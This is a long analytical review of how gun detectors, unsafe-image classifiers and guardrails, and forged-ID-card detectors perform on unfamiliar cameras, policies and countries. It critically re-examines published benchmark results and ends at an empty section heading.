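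In the distortion experiments, black patches raised the number of false boxes across the 892 pictures to between 193 and 240, from a reported 73 on the undamaged ones. Some of these may be guns that the detector did find but enclosed in a box too small to count, because a patch hid part of the weapon. Each of those would register as both a miss and a false alarm. It is unclear from the data whether 73 is the right baseline, because the Corral-Sanz paper's own precision for the undamaged pictures, 95.5%, implies about 40 false boxes. The other distortions produced between 22 and 63, which is fewer than 73 but in most cases slightly more than 40.

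False alarms tend to rise when a detector moves to a new site. The detector will mistake some of the site's fixtures and shadows for guns because its training images did not include them or the site's camera angles. Because guns are rare, operators can reduce the problem by running the detector for a while, treating every alarm from that period as false, and training a second model to filter out similar alarms. Each camera is likely to need its own filter because different views produce different mistakes.

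This filter seems sensible when a fire extinguisher sets off the same false alarm every afternoon, but it may also discard a real gun that resembles a known false alarm. An operator with no gun images from that camera can't measure how often this would happen.

### Has the gap narrowed since 2023?

Real footage remains harder than staged footage even for models trained on it. Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Videos*, compared six existing methods for deciding whether a video clip shows a gun. Accuracy was 67% to 95% on staged clips and 65% to 85% on real clips from the UCF collection. Several versions of their own method reached 100% on the staged clips, but none exceeded 92% on the real ones. They had only 100 real clips across training, validation and testing, so a difference of a few points means little. They appear to have trained the models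 separately for each collection, so the results show how difficult the footage is but not how well a model trained on one collection works on the other.

Other recent papers report high scores on images held back from the collection that supplied the training data, or from what appears to be the same collection:

- *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a precision of 94.3% and a recall of 90.2% on 2,191 unseen images, of which 444 contain no weapon. It infers good generalization from the close match between validation and test scores. The match is good evidence that the model did not simply memorize its training images, but it is weak evidence about other cameras.
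- *Confidence Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection* (2025) merges two public collections into 15,251 images of guns, heavy weapons and knives, and then splits them 80/10/10 for training, validation and testing. Merging adds variety, but it also uses up the second collection, which could have served as a cross-dataset test.
- Mandal, Patra and Mahant (2026), in *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning*, report an AP of 91.9 for guns and 78.5 for knives on a validation set from their combined data.

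Mandal and colleagues built a detector for Indian streets and campuses, but they point out that public weapon collections contain few Indian scenes. They filmed 15 scenes of their own with a phone, but the only weapons in them are rods and sticks. Their images of guns and knives come from a public collection, so the score of 91.9 is weak evidence of how well the detector would find a gun on an Indian street. The system also passes suspicious clips to a vision-language model, which judges how threatening the behaviour is. Mandal and colleagues published measurements only for the object detector, so we can't tell from them whether the second model corrects its mistakes.

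These papers don't show whether the gap has narrowed. The detectors in *CCTV-Gun* date from 2015 to 2022, and newer models have much broader training. They include VLMs and open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever object a text prompt describes. These models were probably trained on images of guns in many more settings, and they may well lose less accuracy on an unfamiliar camera. But broader training can't restore detail that the camera never recorded, and in the UCF frames a handgun is often only a few pixels of barrel. Researchers could test this fairly easily by running a current model on the UCF frames without training it on them, though they would have to make sure that its earlier training had not included these public videos.

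### X-ray images of baggage

In baggage screening, the equivalent of a new camera is a new X-ray scanner. Distance does not make objects look smaller in X-ray scans, but scanners can differ in how they colour materials and how much detail they record. *Seeing Through the Data*, by Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues, tested six detectors on three collections that cover different scanners. The detectors were trained and tested within each collection, so the results do not show what happens when a detector moves to a new scanner without retraining. Mean AP was 85 to 92 on OPIXray and 85 to 93 on SIXray10. On PIDray it was 81 to 91 for bags with one prohibited item and 57 to 77 for items that someone had hidden on purpose. Scores for guns varied much more between collections, with AP of 88 to 91 on SIXray10 but 9 to 51 on PIDray's single-item bags. AP for guns was higher, at 55 to 76, on PIDray's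 deliberately hidden items, so the low scores probably reflect something peculiar about the single-item images. Even with retraining, a detector that scores well for guns on one collection may not do so on another. Prohibited items also had similar sizes and positions in the training and test parts of each collection, so the scores describe familiar conditions, and a detector could do considerably worse on an unfamiliar scanner.

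## How well do classifiers of prohibited imagery hold up when the images or the rules change?

Weapon detectors must handle images from new cameras, but the definition of a gun stays the same. Classifiers that screen uploads and generated pictures must also handle changes to the rules about what is prohibited.

*UnsafeBench* tests how well classifiers work when the images change but the policy stays the same. Qu and colleagues turned the policy's eleven categories into 158 search phrases and ran them on two collections. LAION-5B holds 5.85 billion captioned images from web pages. Lexica is a gallery of pictures made with image generators, mostly Stable Diffusion. Two of the researchers labelled each image, and a third settled disagreements. They kept 5,060 web images, of which 36% were unsafe, and 5,086 generated images, of which 44% were unsafe.

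They then ran eight classifiers on both sets and scored each one only on the categories it was built to cover. Four of the five older classifiers use CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions from 400 million examples:

- NSFW_Detector and NudeNet look for sexual content, and their developers trained them on images from the web. NudeNet is the one that does not use CLIP.
- SD_Filter, which comes with Stable Diffusion, blocks a picture if CLIP places it too close to any of 20 sensitive concepts.
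- Q16 learned from real-world images that people had rated as morally good or bad. It covers nine of the eleven categories, but not sexual content.
- MultiHeaded covers five categories, including sexual content and violence. Its developers trained it on only 800 images, all of them generated.

The other three are the VLMs LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V. The table gives F1 scores for sexual content, the category that most of the classifiers cover.

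| Classifier | Trained to spot unsafe images on | Web images | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Web images | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Web images | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| SD_Filter | Not stated | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | No special training | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | No special training | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | No special training | 0.866 | 0.827 |

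Classifiers with a known training set of unsafe images do worse on the kind of image they were not trained on. NSFW_Detector and NudeNet do worse on generated images, and MultiHeaded does worse on web images. MultiHeaded's gap is larger for violence, where it scores 0.533 on generated images and 0.247 on web images.

MultiHeaded's drop in performance matters most to anyone screening ordinary photographs. Real examples of prohibited content are scarce and distressing to collect, so developers are tempted to train on generated images instead. A classifier trained that way may do much worse on real photographs. Training on more than 800 images might reduce the drop.

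Training data can't be the whole explanation, though, because LLaVA had no special training on generated images and still gained more on them than MultiHeaded did. Some of the generated images may be more explicit. The web images are also only a rough stand-in for photographs, since web collections include drawings and posters. NudeNet's training data includes drawings and pornographic cartoons.

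### How much of the difference is prevalence?

F1 varies with the share of unsafe images, which in *UnsafeBench* differs between web and generated images. In the political category, 41% of web images and 76% of generated ones are unsafe, while in the hate category the shares are 22% and 10%. GPT-4V's F1 moved in the same direction as the unsafe share in ten of the eleven categories, and Q16's did so in eight of its nine. Much of the apparent effect of generated images is therefore prevalence shift.

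The hate category shows most clearly how F1 depends on the share of prohibited images in a test set. GPT-4V's F1 for hate was 0.556 on web images and 0.254 on generated ones. Across both sources, Qu and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 42.5% and a false negative rate of 14.4%. A classifier with those error rates on each source would score about 0.50 on the web images and 0.30 on the generated ones, so the difference in the share of hateful images accounts for roughly two thirds of the drop.

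The same check can be applied to sexual content, where the unsafe share is 69% for web images and 61% for generated ones. If NSFW_Detector's recall and false positive rate had been the same on both, its F1 would still have fallen from 0.783, but to no lower than about 0.73, as long as it does better than guessing. It fell to 0.678, so at least half of the drop is a real loss of accuracy. For NudeNet, the lower limit is about 0.61 and the score was 0.596, so the smaller unsafe share could explain most of its drop.

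This check strengthens MultiHeaded's result, because it did better on generated images even though their lower share of unsafe images should have reduced its score. For violence, the difference in prevalence could have lowered its F1 from 0.533 to about 0.49 at most, which is still far above the 0.247 it got on web images.

Violence is also the only category in which Q16 and GPT-4V went against the trend. Q16's F1 fell from 0.693 to 0.612 on generated images and GPT-4V's from 0.774 to 0.712, even though the share of unsafe images was slightly higher among them. Generated violence does seem harder for both classifiers to recognize.

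None of these scores can be applied to a platform's traffic. The safe images in *UnsafeBench* all came up in searches for unsafe content, so they are probably harder to distinguish from prohibited images than ordinary uploads are. Ordinary uploads should therefore produce a lower false positive rate, but a far smaller share of them would be unsafe. If one upload in a thousand were hateful and GPT-4V kept its error rates from the hate category, only about 0.2% of its flags would be correct. Q16 has a lower false positive rate of 16.6% but misses 30.6% of hateful images, and about 0.4% of its flags would be correct.

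The labels also make the scores less reliable. The labellers agreed only moderately, so some of the "errors" are probably cases where the classifier's answer matched the outvoted labeller's. Qu and colleagues also filtered the generated images more heavily, discarding 29% of those from Lexica as impossible to label, compared with 13% of the web images.

### Paintings, grids and a retrained model

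Qu and colleagues tested whether the painted styles and picture grids common among generated images caused errors by applying them to real images. They started with 40 unsafe web images that NudeNet, NSFW_Detector or Q16 had classified correctly. They used Stable Diffusion to repaint each one "in the style of oil painting" at six strengths, and also rearranged each one into grids of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4. After removing cases where the repainting had changed the content, they had 17 originals and 153 variations.

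The share of correct verdicts generally fell as the painting effect grew stronger and the grids grew finer. Because the classifiers had got every original right, changing the pictures could not raise the score. The steadiness of the decline is therefore better evidence than the fact that the score fell, but with 17 originals, each image accounts for about six percentage points. The test also included no safe images, so the results would look the same whether the classifiers had become less likely to flag any image or could no longer recognize the content.

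By contrast, random noise too faint to see had little effect. The seven classifiers that the researchers could test this way kept between 94.5% and 100% of their correct verdicts. The test doesn't show how well classifiers handle grainy night photographs, where the noise is visible.

Qu and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by training on both kinds of image. They fine-tuned LLaVA on 80% of *UnsafeBench* to make PerspectiveVision, then tested it on the remaining 20% and on five outside datasets. They compared it with GPT-4V and two simpler CLIP-based classifiers trained on the same images. One adds a small trained network to CLIP, and the other adjusts the text prompts that CLIP compares with each image.

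| Test data | PerspectiveVision | CLIP, added network | CLIP, adjusted prompts | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *UnsafeBench*, held-out part | 0.844 | 0.859 | 0.687 | 0.717 |
| SMID (Q16's training images) | 0.557 | 0.365 | 0.623 | 0.532 |
| MultiHeaded's training images | 0.675 | 0.654 | 0.500 | 0.577 |
| NudeNet's training images | 0.986 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Self-harm images | 0.948 | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.924 |
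| Violent behaviour | 0.908 | 0.740 | 0.931 | 0.921 |

The high F1 scores in the last three rows are less impressive than they look because those datasets, as Qu and colleagues describe them, contain only unsafe images: pornographic pictures and cartoons, scars and hangings, and people with weapons. With no safe images to flag by mistake, F1 depends on recall alone, and a model that flagged every image would score a perfect 1.

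SMID does contain safe images, and MultiHeaded's training set probably does too. On these two datasets, PerspectiveVision's F1 is 0.17 to 0.29 lower than on its own test images. The CLIP classifier with the added network drops further, from the best score in the first row to the worst in the second. But in SMID, "unsafe" means that people gave the image a low moral rating, so both the rule and the images changed, and the scores don't separate the two effects.

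Qu and colleagues report an average of 0.836 for PerspectiveVision on the outside datasets, but its five scores average 0.815. They report 0.830 for GPT-4V, but its scores average 0.789. PerspectiveVision leads on both the reported and the recomputed averages. On the recomputed averages, the CLIP model with adjusted prompts comes second at 0.802, although it was by far the weakest of the three trained models on the *UnsafeBench* test images.

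### Newer guardrails on other people's data

The classifiers in *UnsafeBench* date from 2024 or earlier. Since then, developers have mostly moved to guardrails, which are VLMs fine-tuned to judge whether content is safe. Guardrails are larger than the older classifiers and were trained on far more images, but they still tend to do best on data their own developers assembled.

SafeVision (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) was less accurate on two outside datasets than on the two built along with it. On its own datasets, the 8-billion-parameter version was 92.0% and 91.3% accurate, compared with 83.4% and 75.8% for OpenAI's general model GPT-4o. On *UnsafeBench*, where always answering "safe" would be right 60% of the time, its accuracy was 71.4% and its lead over GPT-4o shrank to one percentage point. Its lead was larger on the test set of LLaVAGuard, an earlier guardrail, at 79.5% against 65.8%.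 SafeVision's training images and the web half of *UnsafeBench* both come from LAION collections, so the two may share some pictures, which would make the 71.4% too high.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared QwenGuard-7B, from the LLaVAGuard project, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model of about the same size. QwenGuard scored much higher on its own project's benchmark (0.846 to 0.571), slightly higher on *UnsafeBench* (0.436 to 0.417), and much lower on the paper's own benchmark (0.328 to 0.487). It had also become worse at ordinary questions about images, and sometimes answered a multiple-choice question about traffic with a safety report.

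Piao and colleagues showed that the training method was part of the problem. QwenGuard had learned by imitating model answers. They trained another model on the same data with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for reaching the correct verdict in its own words. It scored lower than QwenGuard on the LLaVAGuard benchmark (0.718) but much higher on *UnsafeBench* (0.624), and it kept its general abilities.

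Wang, Zhu and colleagues made a broader comparison in *SafeAtlas-VL* (August 2026). They trained three guardrails on 1.5 million examples and tested them alongside ten others. The F1 scores below are for the two outside datasets in which guardrails judge an image alone.

| Guardrail | HarmImageTest | LLaVAGuard test set |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVAGuard-v1.2-7B | 0.657 | 0.756 |
| ProGuard-7B | 0.696 | 0.702 |
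| SafeAtlas Guard-8B | 0.684 | 0.717 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 0.624 | 0.671 |
| SafeGuard-VL-7B | 0.642 | 0.577 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety-4B | 0.495 | 0.430 |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 0.264 | 0.183 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision-11B | 0.000 | 0.000 |

LLaVAGuard again does best on its own project's data, but GuardReasoner-VL has no such advantage on HarmImageTest, which its own developers assembled. The best guardrails score around 0.7. Llama Guard 3 Vision probably gets its zeros because Meta designed it to judge conversations about images, not images by themselves. A platform that used it to screen uploads might not find this out until prohibited images had got through.

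The SafeAtlas figures are not from a fully blind test. The model gives each image a risk score from 0 to 100, and Wang and colleagues set the threshold separately for each benchmark, using labelled validation images from that benchmark where they existed. An operator would need its own labelled images to set a threshold this way.

Scores on *UnsafeBench* give a rough sense of progress. GPT-4V's overall F1 in 2024 was 0.709. The best version of Piao and colleagues' model scores 0.722, though on only nine of the eleven categories. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) report 0.641 for their own 7-billion-parameter guardrail and 0.071 for Llama Guard 4. Specialised guardrails that a company can run cheaply on its own computers have therefore about matched, but not clearly passed, an expensive general model from two years earlier. PerspectiveVision scored higher, at 0.844, but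 it was trained on labels by the same three people who labelled the benchmark. Part of its advantage must come from learning how those people apply the policy, which would not help on a platform whose moderators apply it differently.

### Which photographs the datasets leave out

The newer datasets are much bigger, but they aren't samples of what people upload. Wang and colleagues started with 238 million candidate images and kept those that CLIP matched to one of more than 8,480 descriptions of risky scenes. They discarded images that were blurred, too bright or too dark, and excluded identifiable faces to protect privacy. Faces and bad lighting are very common in uploads to a social network, so even a training set of 1.5 million images differs considerably from the images a classifier processes in deployment.

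The guardrail developers also rely heavily on other models for their labels. For bare images, Wang and colleagues kept only those on which GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o agreed about safety. This removes mistakes, but probably also many hard cases. Xu and colleagues kept an image in their larger dataset only if four VLMs all agreed on its category. A model that scores 92% on such images would probably score lower on an unfiltered set. People labeled Xu and colleagues' smaller dataset, but 2,213 of its 2,863 images are generated.

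Xu and colleagues tested classifiers on six public collections of real images, each devoted to one kind of content, and the results were uneven. SafeVision recognized 98.9% of the images in a weapons collection but only 72.6% in a collection of gunmen, while GPT-4o recognized 82.8% and 72.1%. Two older weapon detectors also did much worse on the gunmen, at 44.7% and 31.1%. LLaVAGuard-34B recognized some of the gunmen but none of the weapons, which may reflect a rule that allows a weapon on its own more than an inability to detect guns. Classifiers built to detect other kinds of content also score zero on these collections, which implies that the collections contain no safe images and that the figures measure recall and not the rate of false alarms.

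University researchers generally can't collect images of child sexual abuse, even to test a classifier. Qu and colleagues' ethics board approved their study on the understanding that annotators would see no images that are illegal to view or own, and Wang and colleagues removed pictures that appeared to show minors. An independent check therefore has to happen inside a police force or another organisation that can legally hold the images, and outsiders can't repeat it on the same data. Accuracy figures for adult sexual content are a poor substitute, because a classifier for abuse images also has to judge age.

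### When the policy changes and the image does not

Older classifiers such as NudeNet give an image the same score whatever the rules are, so a platform that changes its rules has to move the threshold or retrain the model. With a VLM, the platform can put the new policy in the prompt. On *UnsafeBench*, GPT-4V's overall F1 was 0.61 when the prompt only asked whether an image was safe, and 0.68 to 0.71 when it included the definition of the category. But a better score under one policy does not show that the model would classify an image differently under another.

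Two benchmarks from 2026 test this by giving the same images different correct labels. SafeEditBench, by Piao and colleagues, contains 62 pairs of images, each pairing an image that is unsafe by ordinary standards with a copy in which an AI image editor has replaced the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled all the images under five policies. The most permissive, L1, allows everything in the set, while the strictest, L5, prohibits 59% of it, including an image of a couple embracing. The overall score is the average F1 across the policies, with accuracy in place of F1 for L1.

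Piao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. After learning from L1 by imitation, the model labelled every image safe, scoring a perfect 1 on L1 and 0 on the other four policies. After learning from L5, it scored 0.844 on L5 but classified only 41% of images correctly under L1, slightly fewer than before training. Reinforcement learning changed the scores much less in either direction.

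Some scores under a single policy are less meaningful than they seem. A model that flagged every image would have an F1 of about 0.74 under L5, and none of the eleven models in the researchers' main comparison did better. The highest L5 score, 0.734, came from GLM-4V-9B, which must have flagged every image under L1, since it got 0% of them right. The average across policies is more informative. By that measure, the researchers' best model scored 0.494 and the general model without any safety training scored 0.487, a negligible difference with so few images.

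PolicyShiftBench, by Song and colleagues, has more judgments, with 2,000 instances, but uses only 265 images. Each of its 28 policies covers one of seven kinds of risk, such as nudity, violence, regulated goods or privacy, in a setting such as medical education, journalism or a family service. For instance, a policy for medical education may allow nudity in a medical context, while one for a family service blocks it everywhere. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each kind of risk, and the correct answer is "unsafe" if any of them prohibits the image. All but three of the images are safe under some sets of policies and unsafe under others.

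Three VLMs first recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon, and a majority vote settled their disagreements. Fixed rules then converted these facts into a label under each policy. People who judged the images without seeing the labels agreed with them 88% to 90% of the time, so a model that scored much above 90% would probably have learned the quirks of the rules.

Song and colleagues also introduced the Policy Shift Score (PSS). It uses pairs of prompts about the same image and the same kind of risk but with different correct answers, and counts a pair as correct only if the model gets both right. The score is the share of correct pairs for each combination of image and risk, averaged over all combinations. A model that flags everything or nothing gets 0%, and random guessing gets about 25%. F1 can't be used to detect that a model flags everything, because such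 a model still gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the instances are unsafe.

The benchmark has two splits. The Adaptive split uses 16 policies from the same family as those Song and colleagues used to train their own guardrail, PolicyShiftGuard. The Shift split uses 12 policies that they kept out of its training.

| Model | Accuracy, Adaptive | Accuracy, Shift | PSS, Adaptive | PSS, Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
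| Llama Guard 4-12B | 52% | 51% | 2% | 1% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 52% | 52% | 11% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 26% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 69% | 43% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70% | 78% | 45% | 56% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86% | 70% | 74% | 70% |
| People | 88% | 90% | – | – |

The two ready-made guardrails at the top of the table were about as accurate as random guessing, and their PSS was well below what guessing would score, so they must have given each image the same verdict almost regardless of the policy in the prompt. The best general models followed the policy in about half of the pairs. Giving the policy as text therefore helps, but a platform that rewrites its prompt cannot assume that the verdicts will change to match.

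PolicyShiftGuard was 16 points less accurate on policies it had not seen than on policies related to its training. Gemini, without any special training, was 8 points more accurate than PolicyShiftGuard on the unseen policies, though PolicyShiftGuard still had the higher PSS. PSS and accuracy can disagree because PSS covers only images whose verdict changes and gives each combination of image and risk equal weight. Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on matched prompts in which one policy allows an image and another prohibits it, and they rewarded it for giving the prohibiting policy a higher score. Without that part of the training, its average F1 fell from 0.769 to 0.592.

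Model size also seemed to matter for SafeVision. Xu and colleagues tested it on eight kinds of content outside its training categories, such as gambling and cults, by adding a definition and four written examples to the prompt. The 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as general VLMs, but the 2-billion-parameter version often kept using its old categories even when the prompt defined new ones.

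Both policy benchmarks are deliberately hard. PolicyShiftBench concentrates on images near the boundary between policies, and L1 and L5 in SafeEditBench are more extreme than most real rules. A typical revision to a platform's rules would change the verdict on only a small share of uploads, so a model with a PSS of 50% could still classify most images correctly afterward. Its mistakes would be concentrated among the images the revision was about, and they would barely lower its overall accuracy. PolicyShiftBench also uses short, structured policies, mostly in English. Real policies are often longer and vaguer, which may make them harder for models to apply.

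The models that follow a policy best may be too slow for platforms to use. In Song and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 took about one second per image and Gemini about six, compared with 0.16 seconds for PolicyShiftGuard. Letting an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, reason before answering raised its average PSS from 19% to 30%, but also raised the time per image from 0.12 to 13 seconds. At six seconds each, a million uploads would take 69 days to check one after another, so a platform would need to run many copies of the model at once or reserve it for images that a faster classifier has already picked out.

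## How well do detectors of forged identity documents work on new countries, cameras and forgeries?

Policy changes are a problem for content screening but rarely affect document checks, because a bank wants to see a genuine card held in front of the camera whatever country it comes from. But the images vary with the issuing country, the customer's phone and the forger's method.

Most research covers three kinds of attack: prints on paper or plastic, images of a card on a screen, and composites, which are cards with altered content, such as a different portrait or name.

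Privacy law makes genuine cards harder for researchers to get than forged ones, which they can produce from a few invented cards. Ruiz, Tapia and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Card Presentation Attack Detection*, reviewed 29 studies and found that over 60% of those proposing a detection method relied on private or in-house images. Detectors trained on the mock-ups in public collections can also learn misleading cues. In DLC-2021, for example, the "genuine" cards are laminated paper and the printed attacks are unlaminated copies, so a detector can identify the prints by their lack of laminate reflections. This wouldn't work elsewhere because real cards vary too much in material.

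### The second PAD-ID Card competition

*Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on images that the entrants never saw. Two German research institutes and the Spanish company Facephi organised it. Entrants submitted their models as software, and the organisers ran them on 23,851 images of cards from Chile, Guatemala, Mexico and Panama. The images cover 5,000 people and 20 versions of the cards, vary in lighting, resolution and compression, and include print, screen and composite attacks.

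In Track 1, all teams trained on the same 12,000 images of mock cards. The organisers had filled card templates from 24 countries with invented people's details and printed them on plastic. The 3,000 "genuine" images were photographs of these cards, and the 9,000 attacks were copies and altered versions of them. In Track 2, teams could use any data they had, including private collections of real cards.

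The table gives each system's equal error rate (EER) and the share of genuine cards it rejected when it accepted 10% or 1% of attacks. The table leaves out some of the weaker entries.

| System | Track | Training images | EER | Genuine rejected, 10% of attacks accepted | Genuine rejected, 1% of attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' Baseline 1 | 2 | 268,000 private | 6.1% | 3.1% | 23.6% |
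| Incode | 2 | 218,000 private, mainly real documents | 6.4% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Organisers' Baseline 2 | 2 | 65,000 private genuine, 56,000 public attacks | 7.1% | 5.1% | 22.7% |
| Organisers' Baseline 3 | 2 | 323,000 private and public | 8.9% | 8.0% | 27.6% |
| Dragons | 1 | 12,000 mock cards | 11.3% | 13.2% | 61.0% |
| Idiap | 1 | 12,000 mock cards | 14.1% | 18.3% | 61.4% |
| Organisers' baseline | 1 | 12,000 mock cards | 16.5% | 27.8% | 77.1% |
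| IDVC | 2 | 140,000 private, mostly Chilean | 23.9% | 52.3% | 76.4% |
| Idiap | 2 | 12,000 mock cards, 54,000 private | 31.9% | 57.2% | 87.7% |
| InvestigAI | 2 | 136,000 public | 34.6% | 70.3% | 94.3% |

Dragons won Track 1 with an equal error rate (EER) of 11.34% (11.44% in the paper's abstract), but at the stricter 1% setting its system rejected 61% of genuine cards. Incode, an identity verification company, won Track 2 with a system that rejected 23% at the same setting.

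Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them with a forged card. With Incode's system at the 1% setting, the bank would accept one forgery and reject about 2,280 honest customers. At the 10% setting, it would accept ten forgeries and reject about 250 honest customers. If the bank sent the rejected cards to human reviewers, they would see about 23 genuine cards for every forged one at the 1% setting.

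A bank would probably do somewhat worse than this. The organisers set each system's threshold using the labelled test images, but a bank has to choose a threshold in advance using other images. Entrants could also submit several models, see their scores and keep the best. In Track 2, seven participants made 49 submissions, but with nearly 24,000 test images, choosing the best probably inflated the results only slightly.

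Tapia and colleagues list 8,000 genuine test images and 5,969 prints for Track 1, but 5,000 and 8,969 for Track 2, so 3,000 images have moved from genuine to print. One table may contain an error, or the two tracks may have labelled these images differently. In Track 1's training images, a mock card printed on plastic counts as genuine, while the test set's print attacks include copies on plastic. If the 3,000 images are such copies, and the organisers scored them as genuine only in Track 1, the two tracks' error rates are not comparable.

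The labels for Track 2 look sound. If 3,000 of the 8,000 "genuine" images were copies, a detector that correctly rejected them would appear to reject 37.5% of genuine cards, but Incode's rejected only 2.6% at the 10% setting. If the organisers used the same labels in Track 1, its entrants had learned to accept plastic mock cards and then lost points for accepting plastic copies. That could help explain why prints were the hardest attack in Track 1, while screens were the hardest in Track 2.

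### Which training images helped?

More training images did not reliably reduce error. InvestigAI used about eleven times as many images as the Track 1 teams, all from public collections, but had about three times the error of Dragons. IDVC had an EER of 22.4% in Track 1 and 23.9% in Track 2, where it used 140,000 private images. Nearly all of those were Chilean, with only about 250 from each of three other countries. IDVC also changed its model between tracks, which may have contributed to the lack of improvement.

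Idiap's two entries are a fairer comparison because both used the same kind of model. When the team added 54,000 private images of cards and passports to its training data, mainly from Switzerland and neighbouring countries, its EER rose from 14% to 32%. About 89% of the added images were genuine, compared with 25% of the mock-card images. The model may have learned that European documents are usually genuine and others are usually forged, which would not help it detect forgeries in four sets of Latin American cards.

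The organisers' baselines suggest that genuine images of the right kind matter most. Baseline 1 was trained on 65,000 genuine images and about 203,000 attacks, all private. Baseline 2 used the same genuine images but replaced the attacks with 56,000 pictures from public collections of mock documents, which raised the EER by only one percentage point. That is a surprisingly small increase, because Baseline 2's genuine images and attacks came from different sources, and it could have learned to recognize the source instead of detecting attacks. Baseline 3 added the public attacks to the full private set, which made the results worse.

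Tapia and colleagues do not say where the organisers' private images came from or which countries they cover. If they came from the same customers or collection process as the test set, Baseline 1's 6% is closer to a score on images from a familiar source than to an estimate of how it would perform at a new bank. This could also explain its good results with borrowed attack images, since its genuine images would closely resemble those in the test set.

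Incode's result is better evidence, since an outside company reached nearly the same EER with its own images. But those images may also have included cards from the four test countries. So the 6% EER shows how well a company with a large collection of real documents can do on someone else's photographs, but not necessarily on cards from a country whose cards it has never seen.

### Was 2025 better than 2024?

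The organisers used the same test images in 2024, so the two editions' scores are directly comparable. The 2024 winner had an EER of 21.87% and rejected 91% of genuine cards at the 1% setting. According to *FakeIDet* (2025), the organisers gave entrants no training images that year because of privacy concerns.

The best entrant's EER therefore fell by 15 percentage points in a year, but the best known performance on these images may have hardly changed. The organisers reused their Track 2 baseline designs from 2024, when the baselines clearly beat every entrant. In 2025, Incode matched the best baseline. Its official ranking score was 0.04 points better on a 100-point scale, which is well within chance.

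Progress in Track 1 is more encouraging. Dragons roughly halved the previous winner's EER using only mock cards that the organisers could legally share and CLIP, the general image model used by several of the content classifiers described earlier. A small but varied set of mock cards is evidently much better than the older public collections. However, some of the large general models that teams submitted took one or two minutes per image, too slow for a customer waiting to open an account. The July 2026 survey by Das and colleagues discusses only these two editions of the competition.

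### The reality gap and the synthetic utility gap

Ruiz and colleagues use "reality gap" for the difference in performance between detectors trained on large private collections and those trained on public mock-ups or synthetic cards, and they cite the competitions as proof. Two Track 2 results fit this description, with an EER of 6% for Incode, which used private data, and 35% for InvestigAI, which used public data. But private images help if they cover the right cards and can make detectors worse if they don't. In Track 1, Dragons and Idiap used only mock cards and beat two teams that had large private collections.

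Das and colleagues use the same term more broadly, to mean the mismatch between test conditions and real use. They agree with the earlier review partly because both rely on the same competitions. Each paper also has an author who took part in the competition. Juan Tapia, who co-wrote the review, helped to organise it, and Raghavendra Ramachandra, one of the survey's three authors, entered the 2025 edition.

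For the survey's own test, Das and colleagues made 140 forged cards with generative models, printed them on plastic and photographed each one with four devices. Adding 136 images of genuine documents gave them 696 images that were new to all nine publicly available models they tested. "Default" in the table means the 0.5 threshold they used for every model.

| Model | Forgeries accepted, default | Genuine rejected, default | EER | Genuine rejected, 1% of forgeries accepted |
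|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37% | 6% | 14% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 18% | 18% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 3% | 28% | 100% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 27% | 38% | 29% | 97% |
| EdgeDoc | 31% | 76% | 47% | 98% |
| Sunlight | 25% | 62% | 51% | 94% |
| Two-branch network | 32% | 82% | 52% | 100% |

All nine models rejected more than 70% of genuine documents at the 1% setting. The three specialised detectors at the bottom of the table did about as well as guessing. The general vision-language models did better, even without training for this task.

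The figures in the last column are rough, because one percent of 560 forged images is five or six photographs, and those might all show the same two cards. Das and colleagues also report identical average scores on forgeries for GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini, so one of those rows probably contains a copying error. For the VLMs, the score is the confidence each model gave in its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejects every genuine card at the strict setting, probably because it gave several forgeries its highest confidence, and any threshold that excludes those forgeries also excludes every genuine card.

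Part of the failure may again come from conflicting labels. Das and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2, the two-branch network and one other detector on DLC-2021 and a Korean collection, KID34K, in which the "genuine" cards are home-made plastic ones. In the new test, home-made plastic cards are the forgeries, so a detector that had learned the training labels perfectly would have accepted many of them. This doesn't explain why the detectors rejected real documents, but it suggests that researchers could reduce the reality gap by agreeing on whether mock cards represent genuine documents or forgeries.

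Ruiz and colleagues also describe a "synthetic utility gap", in which generated images score well on resemblance to real ones but are poor training material. Developers often judge generated training images by this resemblance, commonly measured with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of the features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images. A detector trained on images that score well may still learn to spot traces of the image generator instead of traces of printing or screens.

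Das and colleagues make the same argument, but both works rely largely on the same study of generated attack images, so their paper is not independent support. InvestigAI's failure fits the argument, since part of its training data came from IDNet, a collection of fully synthetic documents. The mock cards in Track 1 also used invented identities, but the organisers printed and photographed them, which may be why they were more useful.

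### Cards from unseen countries

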